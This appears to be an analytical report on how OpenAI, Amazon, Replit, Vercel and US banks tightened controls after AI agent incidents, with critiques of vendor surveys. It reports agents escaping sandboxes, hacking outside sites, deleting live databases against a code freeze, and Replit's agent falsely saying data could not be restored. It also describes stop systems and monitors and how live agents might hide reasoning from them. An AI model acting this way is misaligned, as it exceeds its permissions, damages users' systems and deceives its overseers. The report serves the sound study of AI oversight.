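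OpenAI abandoned training that model. It then paused all other training, testing and tool-based use of its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and done more security testing. This was a broad response to an event with no known victim. In terms of Gordon and Loeb's model, the company may have kept the higher estimate of risk it formed in July, so that a much smaller event was enough to make stopping worthwhile.

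OpenAI's report attributes the second pause to the event of 20 September, though press accounts can suggest a different cause. Condon reported on 26 September that the pause came just hours after OpenAI disclosed several incidents from the summer, in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, separately reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website, which OpenAI had not confirmed. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian-language news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

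### The stop system

On 9 November OpenAI announced a central system for stopping its research models (*Control Room*). *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job gets an identification number when it starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with the central system that the job still has permission. To stop a job, a person or a monitor withdraws the permission, and the model produces nothing more for it. The rest of the job's software may keep running, but the model no longer directs it.

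The software stores each permission briefly to avoid checking every one of a huge number of requests with the central system. As a result, a job can continue for up to 35 seconds after its permission ends. OpenAI says it is working to reduce this delay to zero. If the central system breaks down, the software rejects all requests until it recovers. At the time of the announcement, this last rule applied to research on the most advanced models, and the rest was due to follow within days.

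This is an enforced control, and it sits outside the research code, which many teams write and often change. It should prevent a repeat of the failed automatic stop. It does less about hesitation, because the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something orders a stop. If the September alert had come after 15 minutes, a reviewer had opened it three minutes later, and staff had used their full 30 minutes to decide, the new system would have stopped the agent after about 49 minutes. Almost all of that time would have gone on noticing the problem and deciding what to do. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for the system, nor any figures on how often staff have used it or how many stops were false alarms.

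### Safety cases and reviews before each stage

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. It described full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration. By November every research job that runs an agent needed an approved safety case before it could use a model. The software can check that an approved document exists, but the document's quality depends on the people who approve it. The September case had rested on an assumption that turned out to be false, and safety cases are useful mainly when they lead someone to test such assumptions.

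Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, frontier training has no live internet access and the company continually tests its containment. A safety review comes before each stage as a model moves from research to use by staff and then to public release. The earlier reviews matter because the model behind most of the July intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a review held only before public release would have missed it.

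CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that on 28 September OpenAI also said it would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for reporting its work to users. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and having it persist when a task gets difficult. OpenAI was applying a standard, but the decision does not show that the standard had become stricter after the September incident. GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models whose training OpenAI had paused, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, presented withholding it as a normal product decision.

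### Replaying the July records

OpenAI also tested whether its new monitoring would have caught the July agents by running their recorded activity through the system. It reported the result on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI had put the warning time at more than a day. If staff had then taken two and a half hours to act, as they did in September, they would still have acted more than 27 hours before the breach.

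The result is encouraging, but a replay is an easier test than a live incident. The records already contain the misbehaviour, and the people who built the monitors knew what it looked like. OpenAI says it used hindsight during its investigation to make its monitor better at finding the kinds of behaviour seen in July. If the replay used that version, the monitor was tested on behaviour it had already been improved to find. Recorded agents also cannot react to a monitor, while live agents might hide their reasoning or change their approach if they suspected one. Live agents might also try something that no monitor had learned to recognise.

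A replay also doesn't test how staff respond to an alert. OpenAI's staff received one on 27 June, investigated it and let the agents continue. Replaying a known incident doesn't measure the false alarm rate either, which determines whether staff will still take alerts seriously after a few months. Diario TI notes that the replay was OpenAI's own reconstruction, with no published independent validation.

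The September alert is only one case, but it is better evidence because the monitors caught a live agent that had found a different way out, and the company did not choose the example. Together, the two results make it likely that OpenAI now notices an escape much sooner than it did in July, but they don't show how many escapes it still misses.

### What outsiders examined

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike, among other advisers, to check its findings about the incident and suggest improvements. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied why the agents behaved as they did and published their own report on 26 August. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, compared that report with OpenAI's technical report in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). He complained that OpenAI's report, unlike METR's,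 quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and gives none of the employees' reasoning. The second omission matters more for governance, because readers know that staff let the test continue on 27 June but don't know why.

Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, report that two outsiders, a METR employee and a Redwood employee, spent three weeks with deep access to OpenAI's monitoring and found a number of new weaknesses. The exercise covered the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so it supports OpenAI's decision to strengthen the monitoring but did not test what the company did next.

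Most of the evidence for the later changes comes from OpenAI itself. Its account of the September incident is somewhat more credible because it includes the failed stop and the false assumption in the safety case, which a company seeking only to reassure people would have had good reason to omit. However, no outsider has published a test of the 35-second stop, the ban on live internet access or the reviews before each stage.

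### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic also disclosed in July that its model Claude had "gained unauthorized access" to outside organisations during testing, according to CBS News. OpenAI's similar failure, reported the same month, also happened during tests, so the cause is less likely to be specific to OpenAI's laboratory. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since called for the industry to slow down and submit its models to outside evaluation, and Altman endorsed the idea. But supporting a slowdown doesn't change what Claude is allowed to reach during a test, so it isn't comparable to OpenAI's network blocks or its stop system.

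Google's publicly reported response includes a plan with OpenAI and Anthropic to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. If the body sets common rules for testing agents, it could extend the lessons of July's incidents to companies that had none, but it won't restrict any company until it does so.

Meta appears in the coverage mainly as a contrast to OpenAI. In August, the payments news site PYMNTS compared OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's course in *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. But pace is a poor measure of agent governance, because a developer can train models faster while giving its agents fewer permissions, or pause training without changing any permissions.

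The length of the four developers' published reforms is a poor measure of how well protected each one is. OpenAI's list is long partly because it had two escapes to explain, one of which another company had already made public. A developer that found a similar weakness early and fixed it quietly would have less to publish and might be better protected. To compare the four, an outsider would need to know whether each developer's test agents can reach the internet, what share of the agents' activity it monitors, and how long it takes to stop them after the first sign of trouble.

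## What do companies that use agents change after an outage or data loss?

OpenAI's agents got out while the company was testing and training research models. For most companies that use agents, the more ordinary danger is that an agent deletes something during routine work or an engineer acts on its bad advice. Amazon's case is the best documented and also the most disputed, because journalists obtained internal documents and Amazon published two rebuttals. Replit had a deletion and Vercel had a break-in, and both software companies left a clearer public record of what they changed.

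### The December outage at AWS

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to GeekWire. It affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in a region in mainland China. Amazon said that the outage did not affect computing, storage or databases, and that no customer had asked about it.

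Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role that granted overly broad permissions. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon added that Kiro requests authorisation before acting by default, but that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected". A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve problems without human intervention. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, so outsiders can't tell whether somebody approved the deletion or Kiro didn't need approval.

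AWS says it then added "numerous safeguards" and named one of them, "mandatory peer review for production access". Production means the live systems customers use. The phrase could mean that a colleague must agree before an engineer gets access, which would address the misconfigured role, or that a colleague must check each change, which would address Kiro's decision to delete. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, took it to mean a review of AI-generated changes, but Amazon's wording doesn't mention AI.

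Amazon disclosed the safeguard on 20 February 2026, about two months after the outage, in a post rebutting a Financial Times story. Amazon did not say when the safeguard took effect. Without the story, the public might never have heard of the outage or the safeguard.

### User error or AI error?

Amazon's description and the newspaper's can both be accurate. The agent decided to delete, and the role it was using allowed the deletion, so either a narrower role or a better decision would have prevented the outage.

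Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The permissions did make that possible, but this doesn't settle whether an engineer with the same role would have deleted a live environment to fix a problem. Brent Ellis, an analyst at the research company Forrester, doubts that an engineer would have. In Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding*, Ellis argued that human operators act with an understanding of the whole environment, while an AI will use whatever it can access to reach its goal. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research answered that AI code should be judged against the human error rate.

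Amazon has not published figures that would settle this, such as the number of damaging changes per thousand made by Kiro and by engineers. The nearest evidence is an analysis of 470 proposed changes to open-source software, which found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human code (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*). CodeRabbit, the company behind the analysis, sells code review, and the analysis measured flaws in code rather than decisions to delete a system.

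The dispute matters less for agent governance than it seems to. AWS was the deployer, so the badly configured role was its governance failure even if Kiro worked as designed.

### The March outages in Amazon's shop

On 2 March 2026, Amazon's shopping site showed customers the wrong delivery times at checkout. NDTV reported that, according to internal documents seen by Business Insider, the incident led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, contributed to it. A second outage on 5 March lasted nearly six hours, and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders. Customers could not check out or see prices, and Fortune (2026) reported that more than 22,000 people had complained to the tracking site Downdetector. According to the documents, someone had deployed a change without following the formal documentation and approval process.

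Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of technology for Amazon's shop, examined the outages at the weekly operations meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times obtained a briefing that described a "trend of incidents" and linked it to "Gen-AI assisted changes". The newspaper also reported a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* pointed out that Amazon had always reviewed code, but that a separate approval for AI-assisted work was new.

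In its second rebuttal, published on 11 March, Amazon said that only one of the outages involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the one case, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said it had updated its internal guidance, and called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools "false".

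Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that someone removed the reference to AI from the briefing before the meeting. The reference may have been wrong, or someone may have found it embarrassing, and the deletion alone is weak evidence for either. Treadwell's note to staff is stronger evidence that AI played a part. In it, Treadwell acknowledged that good practice and safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, which a senior manager would be unlikely to write if AI had nothing to do with the problem.

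### The 90-day rules

Business Insider also reported a "code safety reset" lasting 90 days. It covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems, those whose failure can directly affect customers. Engineers changing these systems had to:

- get two people to review the work;
- use an internal tool to document the change and obtain approval;
- use an automated system that applies Amazon's central reliability rules.

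Treadwell described the measures as temporary "controlled friction". Meanwhile, Amazon would invest in "more durable solutions", including fixed rules in software and AI agents that check changes.

Amazon's denial is consistent with this account. A rule that two people must review every change to a critical system also covers engineers who never use AI, so it is not an approval requirement for "engineers working with AI tools". In a narrower denial to a trade magazine, quoted in Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, Amazon disputed that junior and mid-level engineers needed senior approval for every AI-assisted change. The magazine reported no denial of the 90-day rules. The evidence for those rules is therefore fairly good, although it comes from leaked documents. The senior sign-off remains unconfirmed.

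The rules also fit the causes given in the documents. Making the approval tool compulsory directly addresses the cause of the 5 March outage. A second reviewer might have caught the bad advice from the wiki, but only if they knew the page was out of date.

If the 90 days began around the 10 March meeting, they ended in early June. There appears to be no public account of whether Amazon then dropped the rules, extended them or replaced them with the durable safeguards that Treadwell promised.

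### Why add controls and deny that AI was the cause?

A company can sincerely deny that an agent caused an outage and still have good reason to tighten its rules. Peer review guards against mistakes by engineers, scripts and agents, so managers can introduce it without first deciding which was to blame. Amazon says it reviews incidents regardless of their effect on customers, and a weakness that let one person's mistake spread too far is worth fixing whether or not an agent was involved.

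Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep AI out of the explanation. It sells Kiro to other companies, and GeekWire noted that this makes stories about AI-caused outages particularly unwelcome. Quinn, whose firm helps customers reduce their AWS bills, could not recall AWS ever publicly demanding a correction to coverage of a routine outage. When a much larger AWS outage disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services for 15 hours in October 2025, Amazon blamed a bug in its own automation software, so it was evidently willing to blame software that was not an AI product. Quinn was relying on memory, though, and the Financial Times may have made more claims that Amazon considered wrong. Amazon says the newspaper corrected some of its March story.

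The number of incidents counted as AI incidents depends on these choices of wording. The table below is based on the assumption that the checkout errors of 2 March were the case in which an engineer followed an AI tool's advice. Business Insider's and Amazon's accounts suggest this, but Amazon did not give a date for that case.

| What counts as an AI incident | December outage | 2 March errors | 5 March outage | Total |
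|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI was at fault and no person made an error | No | No | No | 0 |
| An agent took the damaging action | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| An AI tool contributed in some way | Yes | Yes | None reported | 2 |

The Financial Times reported that AI tools had disrupted AWS twice in recent months, but the second incident is disputed. Amazon called the claim of a second event "entirely false", and an AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), counts at least two AWS outages and attributes them to Kiro. Anyone who uses that entry as data accepts the newspaper's account over Amazon's on both the number of outages and their cause.

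Researchers studying whether companies tighten their controls after AI incidents would misclassify Amazon if they relied on companies' own descriptions. They would count Amazon as having had no AI incident, even though it added controls after one, and so would underestimate the effect of incidents. Using press reports would correct this error but would over-represent famous companies whose staff talk to journalists. Researchers who searched only for new AI policies would also miss controls such as peer review for production access, which restricts what an agent can do.

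### The target for using AI

While Amazon was adding reviews, it was also pressing its engineers to use AI more. Managers had set a goal of having 80% of developers use AI tools every week and were tracking adoption closely. The target was still in place in May 2026, when Amazon closed an internal ranking of staff by their activity on Kiro. The Decoder reported in *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* that some employees had been giving agents pointless tasks to climb the ranking. Treadwell, who had introduced the 90-day rules, told employees not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

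A usage target works against a review rule because it increases the number of changes people have to check. Amazon had also cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January. Several engineers told the Financial Times they were dealing with more urgent incidents because of the layoffs, according to Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*, although Amazon disputes the connection. One unnamed Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they had stopped reviewing code. That is one person's impression, but a second reviewer adds little protection if neither reads the code.

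Amazon has since changed some of these incentives. In April, during the 90 days, it issued a six-point framework asking teams to use AI only where it adds measurable value and engineers to validate the output, according to Analytics Insight. After closing the ranking, it began counting useful AI-generated code instead of raw activity. By November it had revised its role guidelines for software engineers to put results for customers ahead of how much AI they use (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*). These changes reduce the reward for careless use, but they don't restrict what an agent can access or require anyone's approval.

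### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was trying it out when it deleted his production database, even though he had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data, although a backup existed. The app was only a demonstration, but the database held real data and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

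The code freeze was a written rule that nothing outside the agent enforced. Replit also used the same database for previewing, testing and running an app, so an agent working on a test could destroy live data.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote publicly on 20 July that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". In the post, quoted by Tom's Hardware, he said that over the weekend Replit had "started rolling out" separate development and production databases for each app. It was also "actively working on" a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything, and was working on staging environments, where customers can test a new version before release. Fortune (2025), however, described the safeguards as already implemented. Masad promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV.

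Replit says its development databases have run on separate infrastructure from production databases since 4 December 2025. Customers can check this by opening the production database in Replit's tool, where it is read-only, and looking for a recent order or account from their live app. Replit also tells them to make sure the app has no other database connection, because the protection depends on the live app using the production database that Replit manages.

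The new default protects customers who have never thought about the risk. The engineer Alexey Grigorev had no such protection when he used Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. He could have made the agent ask permission first, but he let it make and carry out the changes itself. A setup mistake on a new laptop led the automation to misidentify which systems were real, and it erased the live site along with a database holding years of course data. AWS support helped him recover the database. Grigorev told Nolan that he hoped others would learn from his mistakes and add safeguards.

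### Vercel and the outside AI tool

In April 2026 an attacker entered the systems of Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, through another company's AI tool. According to Vercel's security bulletin (Vercel, 2026), the attacker first compromised the tool, Context.ai, which a Vercel employee used. That gave access to the employee's Google work account, then to their Vercel account, and from there to internal systems. The attacker read some customers' environment variables, which are stored settings that often include passwords and keys.

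Vercel lets customers mark these variables as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading them later. The stolen ones were not marked, so the attacker could decrypt them.

The attacker exploited access that an employee had given to an outside tool, much as in the Australian Signals Directorate's example of the compromised purchasing agent. Nothing in the bulletin suggests that an agent decided to do harm. According to The Hacker News (2026), Context.ai had detected and blocked an intruder in its own cloud systems in March, but the intruder had probably also taken some users' tokens. Such a token lets one service act inside a person's account on another without a password.

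Vercel's first listed update is from 19 April. The next day it released product changes, which its bulletin lists as stronger defaults for environment variables, a team-wide security overview and an activity log that is easier to search. It closed the incident on 16 October, almost six months later, stating that all remediation was complete.

These changes reduce what a future intruder could read, but they don't block the route this one took. To do that, Vercel would need to restrict which outside tools can connect to employees' accounts, or what those tools can do there. Vercel advised other organisations to check their Google accounts for the compromised app, but it announced no new rule for its own staff's use of AI tools, though it may have introduced one privately.

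### The cases compared

| Case | Control changed | Time taken | Permanent? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, December 2025 | Peer review for production access | Disclosed after about two months; start date unknown | No end date given | No |
| Amazon's shop, March 2026 | Two reviewers, documentation and automated checks for about 335 systems | Within about ten days of the first outage | No; set for 90 days, with no public account of the end | No; known from leaked documents |
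| Amazon's shop, March 2026 | Senior approval for AI-assisted changes (Amazon denies this) | Reported within about ten days | Unknown | No |
| Replit, July 2025 | Separate development and production databases | Rollout had begun by 20 July; separate infrastructure from December | Still in place in current documentation | Yes, customers can |
| Vercel, April 2026 | Stronger defaults for stored secrets | One day after the first listed update | No end date given | Product settings only, not rules for staff |

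Replit and Vercel changed their products, so customers can see the results. Amazon changed how its own engineers work, which outsiders know about only from the company's statements and leaked documents. A survey of public evidence will therefore find more product changes than internal rules, even if companies adopt internal rules more often.

The cases also differ in how much the company had to build. Amazon could require a second reviewer almost at once because it already had engineers and a review process, but every review takes someone's time, which is a reason to end the rule once the outages stop. Replit had to rebuild part of its product. After that, customers didn't have to do anything more to keep the databases apart, and undoing the change would have taken more engineering work.

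## How far does change spread beyond the organisation that had the incident?

Amazon, Replit and Vercel tightened their controls after incidents of their own. Many more companies hear about an incident than suffer one, so if the news alone makes them act, incidents have a wider effect than those cases suggest. The best evidence that news alone can prompt change comes from American banks, which restricted their own agents after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Surveys cover many more companies, but they provide less evidence of this effect than their headlines imply.

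### US banks after the July incident

Reuters reported in November 2026 that several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening controls on the agents they use internally, although no such incident had affected a bank. According to the version of the story in Hindustan Times, several banks set up teams to study how OpenAI's models had got past their restrictions, look for similar weaknesses in the banks' own systems and recommend protections.

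Reuters relied on unnamed banking and industry sources, and some changes have more of them behind them than others.

| Change | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| Limiting what agents can access, for example by separating them from critical systems; getting better at spotting and stopping harmful activity | Four |
| Studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials; reviewing kill switches | Four |
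| Separating agents more firmly from other technology; bringing them into the bank's existing system for managing identities and access | Two |
| Restricting agents' credentials and the activities and systems open to them; isolating test environments from daily operations | Two |
| Limiting how long agents can keep working | One |
| Limiting how much work an agent can do | One |
| Keeping passwords and records out of agents' reach | One |
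| Testing backup processes, such as for loan processing, in case an agent has to be shut down | One |

These numbers can't be added together, because the same person may be counted in several rows. They also don't show how many banks made each change. Some of the changes are limits on agents, but studying a detection method or reviewing a kill switch is preparation for a change that may not follow. Reuters named no bank that had adopted a particular limit, so outsiders can't verify the limits.

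Peter Chapman, chief technology officer at Grasshopper Bank, spoke to American Banker in August, after Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken out during tests. He said the bank would "reinforce the importance" of what data, privileges and environments its models can access. That is a sensible aim, but the statement doesn't identify a rule that became stricter.

### Was it the incident or the regulators?

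Three of the sources said that some access controls existed before the Hugging Face incident and that banks had since tested, reinforced or extended them as needed. According to the German-language version, Reuters' *Insider*, many banks already had such restrictions and had tightened them in the months since the incident. Without knowing how strict the controls were in June, we can't tell how much stricter they became as a result of the events in July.

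Regulators were also asking banks about agents before July. In April, the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve summoned bank chiefs to an urgent meeting about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model*. By June, examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, were asking about AI in routine examinations. Three people told Reuters that the questions covered human oversight, suppliers, plans for failures and whether banks had kill switches (*US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, 2026). The examiners were not yet telling banks what to do, and the OCC's revised guidance on models, issued in April, did not cover agents.

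A bank that reviewed its kill switches in the autumn may therefore have been preparing for its next examination. The incident better explains why teams studied how OpenAI's models escaped, and probably why test environments were isolated, since both relate closely to what went wrong in July. The sources attributed the tighter controls to the incidents. They are well placed to know, though they may also find it easier to cite a famous break-in than a year of questions from supervisors.

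Professional advice could have spread the same changes. Within days of the incident becoming public, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good security practice, published recommendations for security chiefs. TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident* reports that the first steps were to limit unnecessary permissions for the riskiest agents and confirm that staff can shut them down. Security chiefs were then advised to improve monitoring within a month, and to assign responsibility for AI systems and rehearse incidents within a quarter. Much of the banks' list resembles this one. DiMaggio and Powell would expect this similarity in a field where security managers follow the same professional bodies.

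The banks show that tightening can spread to organisations that have had no incident. But banks are unusually likely to react, because examiners ask about their agents. A retailer that faces no such questions could read the same news and change nothing.

### A baseline for the banks

One survey of US bankers predates July. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services, surveyed 230 banking professionals in April for its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026). Asked which part of AI incident response their bank was least prepared for, 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators and 34% chose kill-switch procedures.

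The data do not support the headline of American Banker's article on this finding, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. Respondents had to choose one of four areas as the weakest, and even a well-prepared bank has a weakest area. A banker who chose kill switches might work at a bank that has them but has never rehearsed using them. The percentages are also shares of respondents, not of banks.

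Wolters Kluwer plans to repeat the index every quarter, so later results could show what happened after July, but this question would measure that poorly. The percentages might not move if every bank improved its kill switches and its reporting equally. And if the only change was that banks got worse at compensating customers, fewer people would choose kill switches, making it look as if banks had improved them.

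### The near-miss question

The *AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) came closer to measuring whether trouble leads to change. The research firm Cybersecurity Insiders surveyed 1,253 cyber security and IT professionals for it early that year, with support from the security company Netskope. The report found that 39% had experienced a near miss with AI, and adds, "Of those, 17% changed nothing afterward." A reader would conclude that the other 83% changed something.

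The accompanying chart leads to a much less encouraging result. It appears to divide all respondents as follows:

- 22% had a near miss and made significant changes.
- 17% had a near miss and had not changed their approach yet.
- 51% had no near miss.
- 10% did not know.

The four figures add up to 100%, so the 17% is a share of everyone surveyed. Among the 39% who had a near miss, 44% (17/39) had changed nothing and 56% (22/39) had made significant changes. If the sentence in the text were correct, only about 7% of the whole sample (17% of 39%) would have had a near miss and changed nothing, and the chart would show 7% and 32% instead of 17% and 22%.

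The 56% is based on answers from about 490 people. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, compared with the 2.8 that Cybersecurity Insiders gives for the full survey. The firm says it used stratified sampling, dividing a population into groups and sampling from each, but it doesn't explain in its methodology note how it recruited respondents.

The question's wording is a bigger problem. Cybersecurity Insiders asked about a near miss "that caused you to fundamentally reconsider your security approach". Read strictly, someone whose company ignored a near miss should answer no and be counted in the 51%. The question therefore tends to undercount near misses and overstate the share that led to change. Suppose another 21% of respondents had a near miss, ignored it and answered no. Then 60% had a near miss, and the share that made significant changes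 was 22/60, or 37%. Nobody knows how many people read the question that strictly.

The answers are also hard to interpret because respondents could report only "significant changes" or no change yet. Cyert and March's theory predicts a small repair close to the failure, such as removing one permission from one agent, and a company that had done this might have picked either answer. The question also covered any exposure of sensitive data involving AI, so an employee pasting a customer list into a chatbot would count, even if the company had no agents.

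Cybersecurity Insiders reports planned budget increases as if they had already happened. One of its key findings is that 90% of organisations "increased AI security budgets this year", but it had asked how their investment would change over the next 12 months. A company that sincerely planned an increase could still cut its budget later.

The firm also reports that 52% of respondents say regulation forces change and 47% say a breach does. These are opinions about what makes organisations change, not evidence of what changed any of them. The bankers in Wolters Kluwer's index seemed to give regulation less weight, with 37% naming risk reduction as their bank's main reason for adopting safe AI and 30% naming regulatory compliance. Such answers depend heavily on who is asked and which options they are given.

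### Why do reported incident rates differ so much?

The Cloud Security Alliance published two surveys about agents in April 2026. In *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 65% of 418 IT and security professionals surveyed in January reported at least one agent-related incident in the past year. In *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), 47% of 445 respondents surveyed in September and November 2025 reported an incident. Token Security, which sells software for managing agents' identities, commissioned and paid for the first survey, and the agent security company Zenity did the same for the second. Both companies helped write the questions, and the alliance's analysts handled the data.

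The surveys don't establish that incidents rose from 47% to 65% in a few months, because both covered the previous year and their periods overlap by roughly eight to ten months. The rapid spread of agents may explain part of the 18-point gap, but incidents would have had to rise very steeply to explain all of it. Chance is an even weaker explanation, because two random samples of these sizes would seldom differ by more than about 6.5 points if the true rates were equal.

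The definition probably matters more. In *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, written for Token Security, Simko (2026) describes the 65% as incidents involving "an AI agent or autonomous workflow". A scheduled script that emails a confidential file to the wrong people could count as an autonomous workflow, even though no AI model chose what to do. The Zenity survey's figure covers only AI agents. The two samples may also have contained different kinds of company, and the published results don't separate that effect from the effect of the wording.

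The rate depends on what a survey counts as an incident. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm working for Cequence Security, also found 65%, but for agents that had acted outside their intended scope. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports that more than half of these cases were near misses, caught before they did damage.

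| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | A security incident involving an agent or autonomous workflow | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | A security incident involving an agent | 47% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | Agents exceeding their intended permissions occasionally or sometimes | 53% |
| EMA for Cequence | An agent acting outside its intended scope | 65% |
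| EMA for Cequence | The same, with measurable harm | 29% |
| Cybersecurity Insiders | An operational problem caused by an AI tool | 37% |
| Cybersecurity Insiders | The same, with significant disruption | 8% |

Zenity (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that was supposed to research suppliers but sent one of them a request for a quote. A manager might reasonably respond by correcting an instruction. If researchers counted cases like this as incidents alongside deleted databases, they would find that many incidents lead to no tightening, although some needed little or none.

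### What organisations said they would do next

In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security, 29% of organisations were prioritising risk management, 28% monitoring and 19% control of permissions. The alliance attributes these priorities to incidents, introducing the figures in its press release with the words "As a result". But neither the release nor the online summary compares organisations that had an incident with those that didn't, so they don't show whether incidents affected priorities. The figures also cover only intentions, and "risk management" could mean anything from a committee to a spending limit on every agent.

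Only 21% of organisations had a formal process for retiring agents, and only 11% automatically blocked agents that exceeded their scope. Yet 65% of respondents came from organisations that had had an incident in the past year. If everyone answered all three questions, at least 44% of respondents came from organisations that had had an incident and still had no retirement process, and at least 54% from organisations that had had one and still did not block agents automatically. Some of these organisations may have had good reasons, such as an incident that had nothing to do with retirement, or one so recent that staff were still working on the fix. But an incident clearly does not lead most organisations to adopt every control that experts recommend.

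### Confidence and shadow agents

In the same survey, 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their visibility of the agents in their organisation, yet 82% had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. Assuming again that everyone answered both questions, at least half of respondents reported high confidence and had also found an unknown agent.

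In Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026), chief executive Itamar Apelblat says that many security leaders first say they can see their agents, but change their answer as the conversation continues. He says they may be thinking of the agents their company approved and forgetting the coding agents and small automations that employees set up for themselves.

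The 82% is also an imperfect measure of weak control, because a company that never looks for shadow agents will report none. A company that starts checking its inventory every month will probably report more discoveries the following year and seem to have got worse. The press release's headline says that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but the figure counts companies that have discovered agents they previously didn't know about.

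Zenity's survey has a similar limitation, because organisations could count only the unsanctioned agents they had noticed. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 54% of organisations reported between 1 and 100 such agents.

EMA found an even wider gap between confidence and practice. Although 94% of its respondents were at least moderately confident that their agents did not have excessive access, only 33% said they set agents up with least privilege. Measuring confidence alone would therefore understate how much companies still have to tighten.

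### Who pays for the surveys?

Security vendors paid for or supported all of these incident surveys, and each survey emphasises a problem that its sponsor's products address. Token Security's software finds unknown agents, and the headline of its survey's press release was about them. Zenity monitors what agents do while they run, and its survey led with agents that exceed their permissions. The report that Netskope supported recommends "inline enforcement", meaning software that checks an action before it happens, and Netskope sells such controls.

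Security vendors also commissioned surveys other than the April ones. Koch and Wellbrock cite a finding that 68% of organisations cannot clearly tell agents' actions from employees'. It comes from a survey commissioned by the security company Aembit, which the Cloud Security Alliance published as *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). Strata Identity, another vendor, commissioned the survey in which 84% of organisations doubted they could pass an audit of agents' behaviour or access, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026).

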